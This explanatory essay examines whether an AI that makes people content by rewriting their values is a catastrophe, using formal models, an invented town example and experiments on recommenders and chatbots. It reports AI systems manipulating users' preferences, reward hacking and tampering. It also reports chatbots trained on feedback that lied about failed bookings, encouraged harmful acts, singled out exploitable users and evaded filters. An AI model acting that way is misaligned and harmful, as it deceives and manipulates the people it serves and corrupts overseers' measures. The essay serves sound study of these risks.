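# Would It Be a Catastrophe if an AI Made People Content by Changing What They Value?

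## The question and a worked example

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act according to what people want, value or intend. Most of the field's worries are about an AI that acts against people's wishes, but a smaller literature considers an AI that changes those wishes. A powerful system told to make people satisfied could cure their illnesses and build them better houses. It could also alter the people so that they no longer minded illness or a leaking roof. They would then be content, and would honestly say so if asked.

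Would that be a catastrophe, and would it be the same sort of failure as an AI that simply does the wrong thing? Answering either question requires defining a few terms first.

### Basic terms

A person's *values* are the things they care about for their own sake, including their views on how a life or a society should go. *Preferences* are rankings of options. A woman's preference for the train over the bus reflects her values (she wants to see her mother), her beliefs (the train is faster) and perhaps her mood. Preferences can therefore change while values stay the same. If an AI told her about a rail strike, she would take the bus but still care about her mother. An AI that made her stop caring about her mother would be doing something very different. *Value rewriting* means changing what people care about so that they approve of an outcome they would have rejected.

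*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences more finely, into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means to something else, the long-run commitments that make up an identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. These layers can conflict, as when someone takes on more work to support a family and the work starts to damage the family life it was for.

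Alignment researchers mostly do not distinguish between such things. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. They also classed 53% as treating values as static. That figure is uncertain because their annotators agreed on whether a paper treated values as static or dynamic only about half the time, but Kanwal and Tran, on other grounds, also criticize the field for treating values as static. The assumption matters here because a model that treats values as fixed cannot represent an AI changing them.

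*Contentment* means feeling satisfied with one's life, whatever the reason. A person may be content because her life is going well by her own values, because of a drug, or because she has stopped wanting what she cannot have.

An *optimiser* is a system that searches for whatever actions score highest on its objective, the goal or quantity its designers gave it to pursue. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, call a vastly capable optimiser a "machine superoptimizer". They avoid the word "intelligence" because people associate it with good qualities, and being good at reaching goals does not make a machine modest, honest or open to moral argument. *Misalignment* means that an AI pursues something other than what its designers or users want.

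The *judges* are the people whose approval, feedback or satisfaction decides whether an AI has done well. Developers already rely on judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots. A model produces several responses to a prompt, and human raters say which they prefer. The developers turn many such choices into a reward function and train the model to score well on it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes the result as a partial encoding of human values. Smart and colleagues found that some researchers now let other language models do some or all of the rating. A future system might instead have a whole population as its judges, through surveys or votes. Human judges live in the same world the AI acts on, so it can change them too.

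### Early warnings

The philosopher David Chalmers raised the problem in *The Singularity* (2010) while discussing what goals to give AI++, his term for a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses "values" loosely to cover an AI's goals, desires and preferences. Suppose the designers of AI++ want it to value much of what people value, such as scientific progress, peace and justice. Chalmers says they can either make it value the fulfilment of human values or make it value science, peace and justice directly.

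A machine that values the fulfilment of human values might be one that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values". Its objective depends on whatever people happen to care about, so it can meet that objective by changing what they care about. A machine that values peace directly gains nothing by making people indifferent to peace. The danger Chalmers sees with this second kind of machine is that it might compete with people over the things it values. If it valued discovery for its own sake, for instance, it might try to keep the laboratories for itself. A machine that values peace could still change people's values if making everyone love peace were the quickest way to achieve it, but it would not count their new approval as the success.

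Chalmers states the warning in a single sentence and does not say how the change would come about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell recommends the design Chalmers warns about. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, and which start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, reports that Russell also warns, in his book *Human Compatible*, against the temptation to use AI to engineer what people prefer.

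Muehlhauser and Helm supplied the argument that Chalmers had left out. They imagine a genie that will enforce one set of moral principles throughout the universe. Like a superoptimizer as they expect it to be, the genie has enormous power to reshape reality and follows instructions literally, without a human servant's common sense. They then consider what it would do under different moral theories. If told to maximise pleasure, such a machine might restructure human brains so that one easily supplied experience, such as lying still on the ground, felt as good as anything can. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a similar example in which people are happiest "sitting quietly in jars".

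Muehlhauser and Helm think the result would be much the same even if the machine were given a better theory, on which what matters is that people get what they want. A machine told to maximise the satisfaction of human desires could probably score higher by rewiring people to be fully satisfied lying on the ground than by running a utopia that catered to their present preferences. They give two reasons.

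One is that individual preferences are incoherent. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate and turned against it when they heard its death rate, although both figures described the same odds. If a person ranks A above B under one description and B above A under another, no world can satisfy both rankings. A machine can therefore never score perfectly while it leaves her preferences as they are, but it can score higher by changing them so that they no longer conflict.

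The other is conflict between people. In a zero-sum contest, such as two candidates seeking the same office, one person's gain is another's loss, so no arrangement of the world satisfies everyone. Such conflict would disappear if everyone wanted only to lie on the ground, because there would be enough ground for all.

Both reasons limit how satisfied people can be as they are, but neither is enough to show that rewiring would be the machine's best option. For that, the machine must also be able to rewire people reliably and without using many resources, which Muehlhauser and Helm get from their assumption that it is enormously powerful, and its objective must count the desires people have *afterwards*. I think this last condition matters most.

 

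If the objective were to satisfy the desires people held when the machine started work, a population lying on the ground would score very badly, however incoherent those desires were. Removing incoherence and rivalry wouldn't require such a drastic change anyway, since a machine could make people consistent and uncompetitive and still leave them music and friendship. The machine leaves people wanting only to lie on the ground because that desire takes so little to satisfy.

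The people in this argument do get what they want, and none of them is under an illusion. Muehlhauser and Helm specify that they mean desires that actually come true, not ones that people merely believe have come true.

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard informally sketched a design for safe AI, which he restated in a 2008 paper as a demand that highly intelligent machines value the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. He withdrew the idea in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), because such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* gives a more formal statement of the problem, simplified here. Let *F* be a possible future, *u*₀ a person's values when the machine starts work, and *u*_F the values the same person would have in that future. Then *u*₀(*F*) and *u*_F(*F*) rate the same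 future by the person's earlier and later values. A machine that maximises *u*_F(*F*) can raise its score by changing *u*_F, but one that maximises *u*₀(*F*) cannot gain that way, because *u*₀ is already in the past.

### The town case

In an invented example, an AI runs a town, and its objective is to raise the town's yearly satisfaction, which the townspeople report on a scale from 0 to 100. At the start, they care about their health, families, work and homes. These are their *old values*. The AI can give them *new values*, under which they want only quiet rest. It has three options, and the table shows how each scores under both sets of values.

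| What the AI does | Score by the old values | Score by the new values |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 50 | 40 |
| Repairs the town (housing, medicine) | **75** | 30 |
| Rewrites people to want only quiet rest | 10 | **95** |

Under the old values, repair scores highest, 25 points above doing nothing, and rewriting scores lowest. Under the new values, rewriting scores highest by 55 points, and repair scores lowest because building sites and clinic appointments disturb people's rest.

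The AI sees only the scores in the table that people actually report, and they report by the values they hold at the time. If it does nothing, they report 50, and if it repairs the town, they report 75, both by their old values. If it rewrites their values, they report 95 by the new ones. An optimiser with this objective therefore chooses rewriting. The townspeople would have given that future a 10 if someone had shown it to them beforehand, but no survey records that score.

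The example leaves out several things that would make the outcome easier to condemn. The AI does not fake the survey or deceive anyone, the rewriting does not hurt, and the same people live just as long. The example also assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same before and after the change, which is doubtful. The order of the options within each column does not depend on this assumption, but the AI's choice does, because it compares 95 with 75, and people gave those scores by different standards.

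### Two separate questions

Is the rewritten town a catastrophe? And is rewriting a distinct kind of failure, or ordinary misalignment with an unusual result? Answering one question does not settle the other, because an AI might ruin a town through an ordinary mistake in its objective. It might also nudge the town's taste in music towards songs that are easier to supply, which could involve the same mechanism as rewriting but do little harm.

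The townspeople's approval makes the first question harder to answer because people usually recognise a disaster by its victims' testimony, and here nobody complains. Any objection has to come from values that nobody in the town still holds, from an outsider, or from a standard that does not depend on approval. Chalmers writes that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster "relative to our values", but in the town "our values" refers to different values before and after the rewriting. Still, one cannot simply dismiss the approval. People often come to endorse changes they once dreaded, such as parenthood, and few would call their later view worthless. But the AI picked the new values because they would produce approval, so the townspeople would approve whether or not the change had done anyone good. How much their approval counts depends on what makes a life go well and on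 what "catastrophe" means.

The old values may also conflict with each other. Muehlhauser and Helm describe Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't. She might welcome some rewriting. Hibbard, in his 2019 comparison with Russell, leaves open how people today would value futures in which their values have changed. The 10 in the table is an assumption, and it could be much higher for a milder rewriting.

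The second question is difficult because approval is also the usual test of alignment. Kanwal and Tran describe the field as counting alignment a success when a system reliably produces outcomes that people judge desirable or acceptable. The town whose values were rewritten passes that test. They conclude that a definition based on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets its results by shaping what they want. One reply is that the definition only needs to specify when those preferences are measured. If the AI is held to the values people had at the start, the town becomes a familiar case of misalignment, in which the designers wanted one thing and specified another. The opposing view is that rewriting differs from ordinary misalignment because it changes the people who would otherwise have noticed that something had gone wrong and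 tried to correct it.

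## How training can reward an AI for changing what people want

Stuart Russell believes that a weaker version of this is already happening on social media. The New Statesman quotes him as saying that content-selection algorithms learned to modify "the user's mind", because a more predictable user is more likely to click on the next item. Their designers had expected them to get clicks by showing users more of what they already liked. Russell thinks people with extreme preferences are easier to predict, so an algorithm that collects clicks could push people towards extremes without anyone planning it.

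Outsiders can't easily check the part of that claim about what existing algorithms have done. When the World Economic Forum asked Russell how AI drives polarisation, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because social media companies don't share their records of trillions of interactions a week. Clicks are also poor evidence of changed preferences. A user who discovers a new channel and watches forty of its videos may have the same tastes as before and just know better where to find what she likes.

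The other part is that an algorithm *could* earn more reward by changing its users than by serving them as they are. Whether this is true depends on how the algorithm is trained, and simple arithmetic is enough to test it.

### The person as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In this field, a system's "environment" is everything it acts on. A warehouse robot's environment is shelves and boxes, while a video recommender's is mostly the user. The recommender acts by showing a video, and its reward is a click or a minute of watching.

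The user's clicks depend on her tastes, beliefs and mood, and the videos she has already watched affect all three. If one sequence of videos leaves her easier to please, she will click more later, and training will strengthen the behaviour that produced it. The system doesn't need a concept of taste or any wish to manipulate her. Training favours behaviour with a higher total reward, and the total can rise because the recommendations improved or because the user changed.

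The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves this out. It describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which a single fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to people who change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩:

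- *S* is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as a town with leaking roofs or with sound ones.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states a person can be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers everything in the person that affects how she rates the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ and the person to θ′ when the AI takes action *a* in state *s* with the person in θ.
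- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step. There is one such function for every θ.

An ordinary Markov decision process has no Θ and only one *R*. In a DR-MDP, the same person can score the same step differently before and after she changes, so someone has to decide which score counts. An obvious choice is to use the person's score at the time of each step and add these up. Carroll and colleagues call the total *real-time reward*. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time comes close to maximising real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. The number of steps in the total is the *horizon*, *H*.

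A cognitive state includes much more than values. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at that moment, and those methods pick up moods and mistakes along with values. So showing that an AI can gain by changing θ doesn't show that it can gain by changing what someone cares about for its own sake. It might do just as well by deceiving her or cheering her up.

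### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has a user called Bob and an AI that can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, Bob believes in them at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. These are his scores for each action:

| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
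| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer, but once influenced, he always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing. No plan is best by both his natural and his influenced scores.

Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward over *H* steps. Doing nothing earns 10 at every step, for a total of 10*H*. Showing Bob conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 the first time, because he is still in his natural state, and 100 each time after that, for a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1). Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and influence earns 0. Over three, doing nothing earns 30 and influence earns 100, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. These totals match the paper's main text, where influence earns more at any horizon above two. Two tables in the appendices are inconsistent with these totals,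 as one has influence earning more at every horizon and the other has it earning more from two steps on.

An appendix uses the same numbers for a different story, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has more energy she is glad of it and wants more nudges. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Yet the two cases are mathematically identical, so the arithmetic can show that an AI gains by changing someone, but not whether the change is bad.

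Real-time reward can also favour a change that the person rejects both before and after it happens. In another appendix example, a person in her original state gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence. In her changed state, she gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. But the AI collects only 5 points per step by leaving her alone and 20 by keeping her changed, so it keeps influencing her until the last step. It gains because the changed person scores both options higher, not because it is acting as she prefers in either state.

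Like the AI's choice in the town, this result depends on a point meaning the same before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues regard that as a reason to doubt real-time reward as an objective. It's a good reason, but the incentive remains, because a system that adds up clicks or ratings counts them equally before and after the change, whether or not its designers believe they mean the same thing.

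### When a one-off cost is worth paying

Theorem 1 of the paper generalises the lesson from Bob. It covers cases with a finite number of states and actions, in which

- the person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the original one;
- every action has a certain outcome;
- only a particular influence action, in a situation the AI can reach, moves the person into the changed state;
- the person can never go back.

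According to the theorem, if the AI can earn a higher long-run average score per step after changing the person than the best it can earn by never changing her, then every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change her. This holds for any fixed difference between the two averages, however small.

The reason is that the AI loses points only once by changing the person. It may have to spend some steps getting into position, and it may then get a terrible score for the influence itself. But the higher average score afterwards adds points at every later step, so the gain eventually exceeds the loss. If the AI loses *C* points by changing the person, compared with leaving her alone, and then gains *g* points per step, it comes out ahead when more than *C*/*g* further steps remain. With Bob, *C* is 110 (the AI loses 100 and forgoes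 10) and *g* is 90, so the AI needs two further steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the AI stops, but the same calculation applies to an AI that never stops.

The theorem is about the best possible policies, which real training may never find. The required horizon may also be longer than any that developers use. The theorem also doesn't apply when changed people are no easier to satisfy. For example, an AI that could only turn the townspeople into perfectionists would have no reason to change them.

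In the town case, suppose rewriting is permanent and people rate the year it happens by their old values. They give that year a 10 and every later year a 95. Repair earns 75 every year, so over *H* years it earns 75*H*, while rewriting earns 10 + 95(*H* − 1).

| Years counted | Repair | Rewriting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | **75** | 10 |
| 3 | **225** | 200 |
| 4 | **300** | 295 |
| 5 | 375 | **390** |
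| 10 | 750 | **865** |

An AI that plans only four years ahead repairs the town, but the same AI planning five or more years ahead changes what the townspeople want instead, even though the designers have not altered what it measures.

The AI's score also depends on when people are surveyed. The first section's comparison of 95 with 75 used only what people reported after the AI had changed their values, so their earlier objection did not lower its score. Earlier objections also don't count under an objective that scores everything by people's final opinion. Carroll and colleagues include that objective among the eight notions of alignment they compare, and they think the usual way of training chatbots resembles it, because raters judge a response after reading it.

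### Side effects and incentives

Almost anything an AI does will change people somewhat, so deciding whether it influenced them requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the way a person's cognitive state would have developed if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* when every policy that is optimal for it makes the person's cognitive state develop differently from that baseline.

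This definition deliberately includes accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI rewarded only for acting at random. If its actions happened to change people, it would count as having an influence incentive, even though their reactions don't affect its score. Other researchers use a narrower definition, under which an incentive exists only if controlling the person's cognitive state would change the AI's score.

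People in the town who live in dry houses for ten years may stop caring much about housing. That would be a side effect of repair, and the AI would have scored just as well if they had gone on caring. But the whole advantage of rewriting comes from the change in people's values. If they kept their old values, the AI would get a 10 every year.

Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because side effects can still do great harm. But an incentive in the narrower sense tends to make people easier to satisfy, which a side effect has no particular tendency to do. A more capable optimiser will also be better at exploiting such an incentive.

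### Predictable people or easily pleased people

Russell argued that an AI that gains by changing people will make them more predictable, and the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann makes a similar argument in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She starts from *performative prediction*, meaning a prediction that affects the thing it is about. For example, a recommender's forecast of what a user will watch determines what it shows her, and so affects what she watches. Such a system can become more accurate by learning more from past data or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to forecast.

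Firms profit from accurate forecasts, so Ammann expects this steering to make people's values simpler and more alike. She imagines an AI assistant that narrows its user's tastes until he always asks for burger and fries. The assistant then no longer has to guess when he might like to try something new. As evidence, she cites studies in which existing recommendation platforms favoured popular items and made their recommendations more uniform.

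Micah Carroll, the DR-MDP paper's lead author, disagreed in a comment on her post. He argued that an AI gains from any change that raises its reward, and that making people more predictable is only one such change. It could instead make someone's values shift constantly, as long as they stayed in a range where almost anything the AI did would score well. He added that most recommenders pick the item a user is most likely to click on now, so they can't plan to make users more predictable next month, and the clickbait they favour may make users less predictable. He therefore sees the uniformity that Ammann cites mainly as a side effect.

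Carroll thinks multi-step reinforcement learning explains more than performative prediction does, because value change usually takes many interactions and performative prediction, as researchers have formalised it, covers only one step. He also objected that Ammann's account makes the problem look like the fault of profit-seeking firms. Even a well-intentioned designer would have to tell the AI which changes in people's values are acceptable, and nobody knows how to specify that.

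Ammann accepted much of this. She replied that the pressure towards predictability comes from performative prediction and commercial motives together, and that whether something is a side effect depends on what one counts as part of the optimiser. A recommender may optimise only for the next click, while the company running it keeps whichever version makes the most money over a year. The company and the software together can then select for changes in users that the software alone would never optimise for.

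Carroll has the better argument about what people would turn into. Theorem 1 refers only to a higher average score, not to predictability. If restless, changeable people had given higher scores than restful ones, the AI in the town would have made people restless and changeable. Simple values may often be the easiest to satisfy, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Ammann's point about boundaries still holds despite Carroll's criticism, and it makes the most obvious remedy harder to apply.

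### Why neither a short nor a long horizon solves the problem

That remedy is to train AI systems to optimize only for the next step. A short horizon removes some incentives. An AI that optimizes over three steps cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten, and it has no reason to give up reward now for a benefit that arrives too late to count. In the town, any horizon under five years would be short enough to remove the incentive.

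But a system with a short horizon also ignores the later drawbacks of influencing users. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes users trust the recommender less tomorrow. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon will account for the later losses and show real news. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for the system to gain from making users addicted.

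Some kinds of influence are rewarded only over a middle range of horizons. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence lowers reward at first and then brings benefits that shrink with every step, so it is the best policy only at horizons from 6 to 15. In a more contrived case, influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. No single horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

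It can also be hard to know what a system's horizon is. Some recommenders choose one item at a time but rank items by a longer-term prediction, such as how long the user will stay in the session. Developers repeatedly deploy the system, collect new data and retrain the predictor. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate predictions and a stable environment, this cycle arrives at the same policy as reinforcement learning on the long-term measure. Engineers could therefore get farsighted behaviour from a system they believed was shortsighted. On real platforms, predictions are less accurate and the environment is less stable, and it is unknown how much this weakens the effect.

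Training a chatbot to plan only one step ahead may still reward it for influencing users, because a model that flatters a user can be rewarded in the same exchange. Such a short horizon would also make many systems less useful. For example, a tutor that plans only the next exercise cannot plan a course.

### What happened when researchers trained such systems

Experiments can test whether training leads an AI to act on these incentives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a learner designed to be shortsighted would stay that way. In one test, the learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a whole point in the next round, so a shortsighted learner should always defect. With ordinary training, the learner almost always did.

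The researchers then added population-based training, in which an outer program runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each was still optimising only its immediate reward. This was partly because the outer program scored them after several rounds, so it was more likely to copy those whose earlier moves had left them better off. This is a small version of the situation Ammann described, in which the selection process around the learner takes longer-term results into account.

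Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Whenever it put a topic at the top of the page, the simulated user's interest in that topic rose. Over 20 trials, populations of 20 recommenders became accurate faster with the outer program than without it, and their users' interests drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, the outer program increased the drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, and reduced it among less accurate ones. This fits the idea that only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma test, which involved no real or simulated people, this experiment had simulated users whose interests changed. But each interest was just a number that set the chance of a click, and the researchers had built the drift into the simulation.

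In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to measure the conflict between old and new preferences directly. Their simulated users' preferences drifted towards whatever the users expected the recommender to offer. Users with particular preferences also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over time. They then scored the content users chose against the preferences users had at that moment, the ones they had started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

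| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortsighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. The town shows the same pattern. The shortsighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. Training therefore rewarded the long-term recommender for changing simulated users' preferences. But the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real platforms may not be like that. A preference in this simulation is also only a liking that explains the next choice, which is much narrower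 than a view about how one's life should go.

Language models came next. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. They had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, they trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback. The conversations were of four kinds, and most involved only one or two exchanges' worth of feedback:

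- In therapy-style chats, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the risks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.
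- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy chats "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating the other 98% properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language no longer showed any difference from the original model. Training Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, produced the same kinds of harm.

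Adding safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the model being trained learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

Williams and colleagues did not measure whether the model changed anyone's values. The therapy users already wanted the drugs, and the travellers who believed the false confirmation gained a false belief, not a new goal. The users who hesitated over a harmful choice came closest to a change in values, since the model changed what they did, but people can be talked into an action while their values stay the same. The training clearly did change the feedback. The experiment also provides little evidence about long horizons. The researchers tried training over as many as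 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attributed this to unstable training.

More recent work brings training closer to real users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for training a model directly on people's ordinary conversations with it, using each user's long-term history and their reaction to each reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) reports on a Qwen3-8B model that kept learning over 1,500 interactions while the researchers introduced three user preferences one after another. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones. In a test of how fast it adapted, its win rate passed 85% after 50 interactions and 95% after 200.

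These results are about models adapting to users, so they are not evidence that models change what users value. But a model that keeps learning from the same people fits the DR-MDP, because it can affect the people who supply its reward. Evidence about effects on users has to come from studies of human participants. In one such study, *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice over five days. Several changes in how they dealt with AI came mainly from repeated exposure, not personalisation.

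*Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticises current reinforcement learning for language models because it counts only people's immediate preferences and ignores how those preferences might deteriorate over time. The paper proposes tracking users for longer and turning the measurements into rewards or limits during training. That could expose slow harms, as a longer horizon does for clickbait. But it would also extend the period over which a model could be rewarded for changing its users. If the measurements included users' own reports of their satisfaction, the model would have the same objective as the AI in the town.

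## Whether changing the judges differs from ordinary misalignment

An AI rewarded for people's approval can raise its score by changing their values, without improving anything for them. In the town, it could also lie about what it has done, falsify the survey, or make people feel good whatever happens to them. Whether changing people's values is a special kind of failure depends on how it compares with these alternatives.

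### Four ways to win approval without earning it

Suppose the AI leaves the roofs leaking but sends every household a report saying they have been fixed, with fake photographs of dry attics. People who believe the report rate the town 75. They are still judging by their old values, and the rating would be fair if the report were true. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained misled users in a similar way when it told them that a failed booking had gone through.

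The AI could instead tamper with the record of people's verdict. The townspeople answer 50, and the AI enters 95. Nobody's beliefs, feelings or values change.

Or it could give people pleasure directly, with a drug or electrodes. They would still care about their health and families, and would know that the roofs leaked, but they would feel so good that they reported 95.

Rewriting needs no lies, false entries or artificial bliss. People know that their roofs leak, and they honestly report 95.

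| What the AI does | Are the old values intact? | Would people object if they learned everything? |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about the repairs | Yes | Yes |
| Falsifies the survey | Yes | Yes |
| Stimulates pleasure | At first | Probably, once the stimulation stopped |
| Rewrites values | No | Not if the rewriting was thorough |

Pleasure is the hardest of these to classify. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre through an electrode. They became addicted to pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep. They may have stopped wanting food, or the stimulation may have overpowered a desire they still had. With people, one could test this by switching off the current and seeing whether their old concerns came back.

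*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which gives her a false belief. It might pressure her into thinking that economic needs should override environmental protection, which changes how she judges the same facts. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her verdict while leaving her beliefs and values unchanged.

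An AI can also change people's values by deceiving them. It might make people stop caring about their relatives by lying about what the relatives had said. If people still didn't care after learning the truth, the lie would have changed their values as well as their beliefs.

### The case that rewriting is an old problem

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer has to define happiness in code, and ultimately in mathematical operators and memory addresses. If the definition differs from what the programmer meant, the result may be *perverse instantiation*, Bostrom's term for an AI achieving its stated goal in a way its programmers neither foresaw nor wanted. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares this to the stories about genies and King Midas.

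The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a summary of Bostrom's examples. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbade it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres. Such an AI may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, and the programmers' intentions matter to it only when knowing them helps it reach that goal.

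The town fits this pattern. Its designers wanted a better town and told the AI to raise reported satisfaction, and the AI did so in a way they had not considered. It hardly matters whether an AI forces a grin by paralysing the face or stimulating the brain, and a sceptic can say it matters just as little whether the AI raises satisfaction by acting on people's nerves or by changing their values.

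Research on existing systems describes the same pattern in other terms. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimises for it. The machine-learning version is *reward hacking*, which *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) defines as an AI exploiting gaps in its evaluation to score well without meeting the objectives of the people it works for. Research reviewed in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) indicates that reward hacking increases with stronger optimisation of an imperfect measure.

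Researchers already count flattering a rater into giving a thumbs up as reward hacking, and changing her so that she gives more thumbs up looks like a further step in the same direction. In his comment on *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Micah Carroll likewise described changing people's values to gain reward as "a form of reward hacking".

Everitt and colleagues offer a more exact category, *reward tampering*, which means improperly influencing the process that produces the reward a system receives. They distinguish this received reward from the reward that would encourage the intended task. An AI that only exploits a loophole in a badly written reward function, without influencing that process, is gaming the function rather than tampering with it.

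In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly gives it reward for rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that simply maximises its reward tampers with the reward function by setting both rewards to +1, then collects everything. In a second example, the agent tampers with the information the reward function receives by, in effect, taping pictures of diamonds to its camera.

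Lying about the repairs is like taping pictures to the camera, and falsifying the survey is like changing the payments. Rewriting the townspeople's values also resembles changing the payments if we think of the townspeople as a device that turns the state of the town into a score. Everitt and colleagues similarly write that social media algorithms already tamper with their reward process if their intended task is to serve useful content and they influence users' emotions to get more likes.

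### A child who chooses which parent to ask

An AI has an especially strong incentive to tamper when it is still learning its goal from people while acting on that goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends. The child knows that its mother will say banker and its father will say doctor. The banker goal is easier to meet and yields 10 points, while the doctor goal yields 1, so the child asks its mother. It already knew what each parent would say, so it learns nothing from asking and picks its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

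Now suppose that asking the mother costs one point, whichever goal the child ends up with:

| Whom the child asks | Points by the banker goal | Points by the doctor goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mother (says banker) | 9 | 0 |
| Father (says doctor) | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both goals. But the child will score itself by the goal it receives, so it compares 9 points for becoming a banker on its mother's advice with 1 point for becoming a doctor on its father's. It still asks its mother, giving up a point by either goal to get the easier one.

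Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the goal it should expect, on average, to end up with, and *unriggable* if that average is the same whatever the agent does. A process is *uninfluenceable*, which is a stricter condition, if facts outside the agent's control fix the goal and the agent's actions can only help it find out what that goal is.

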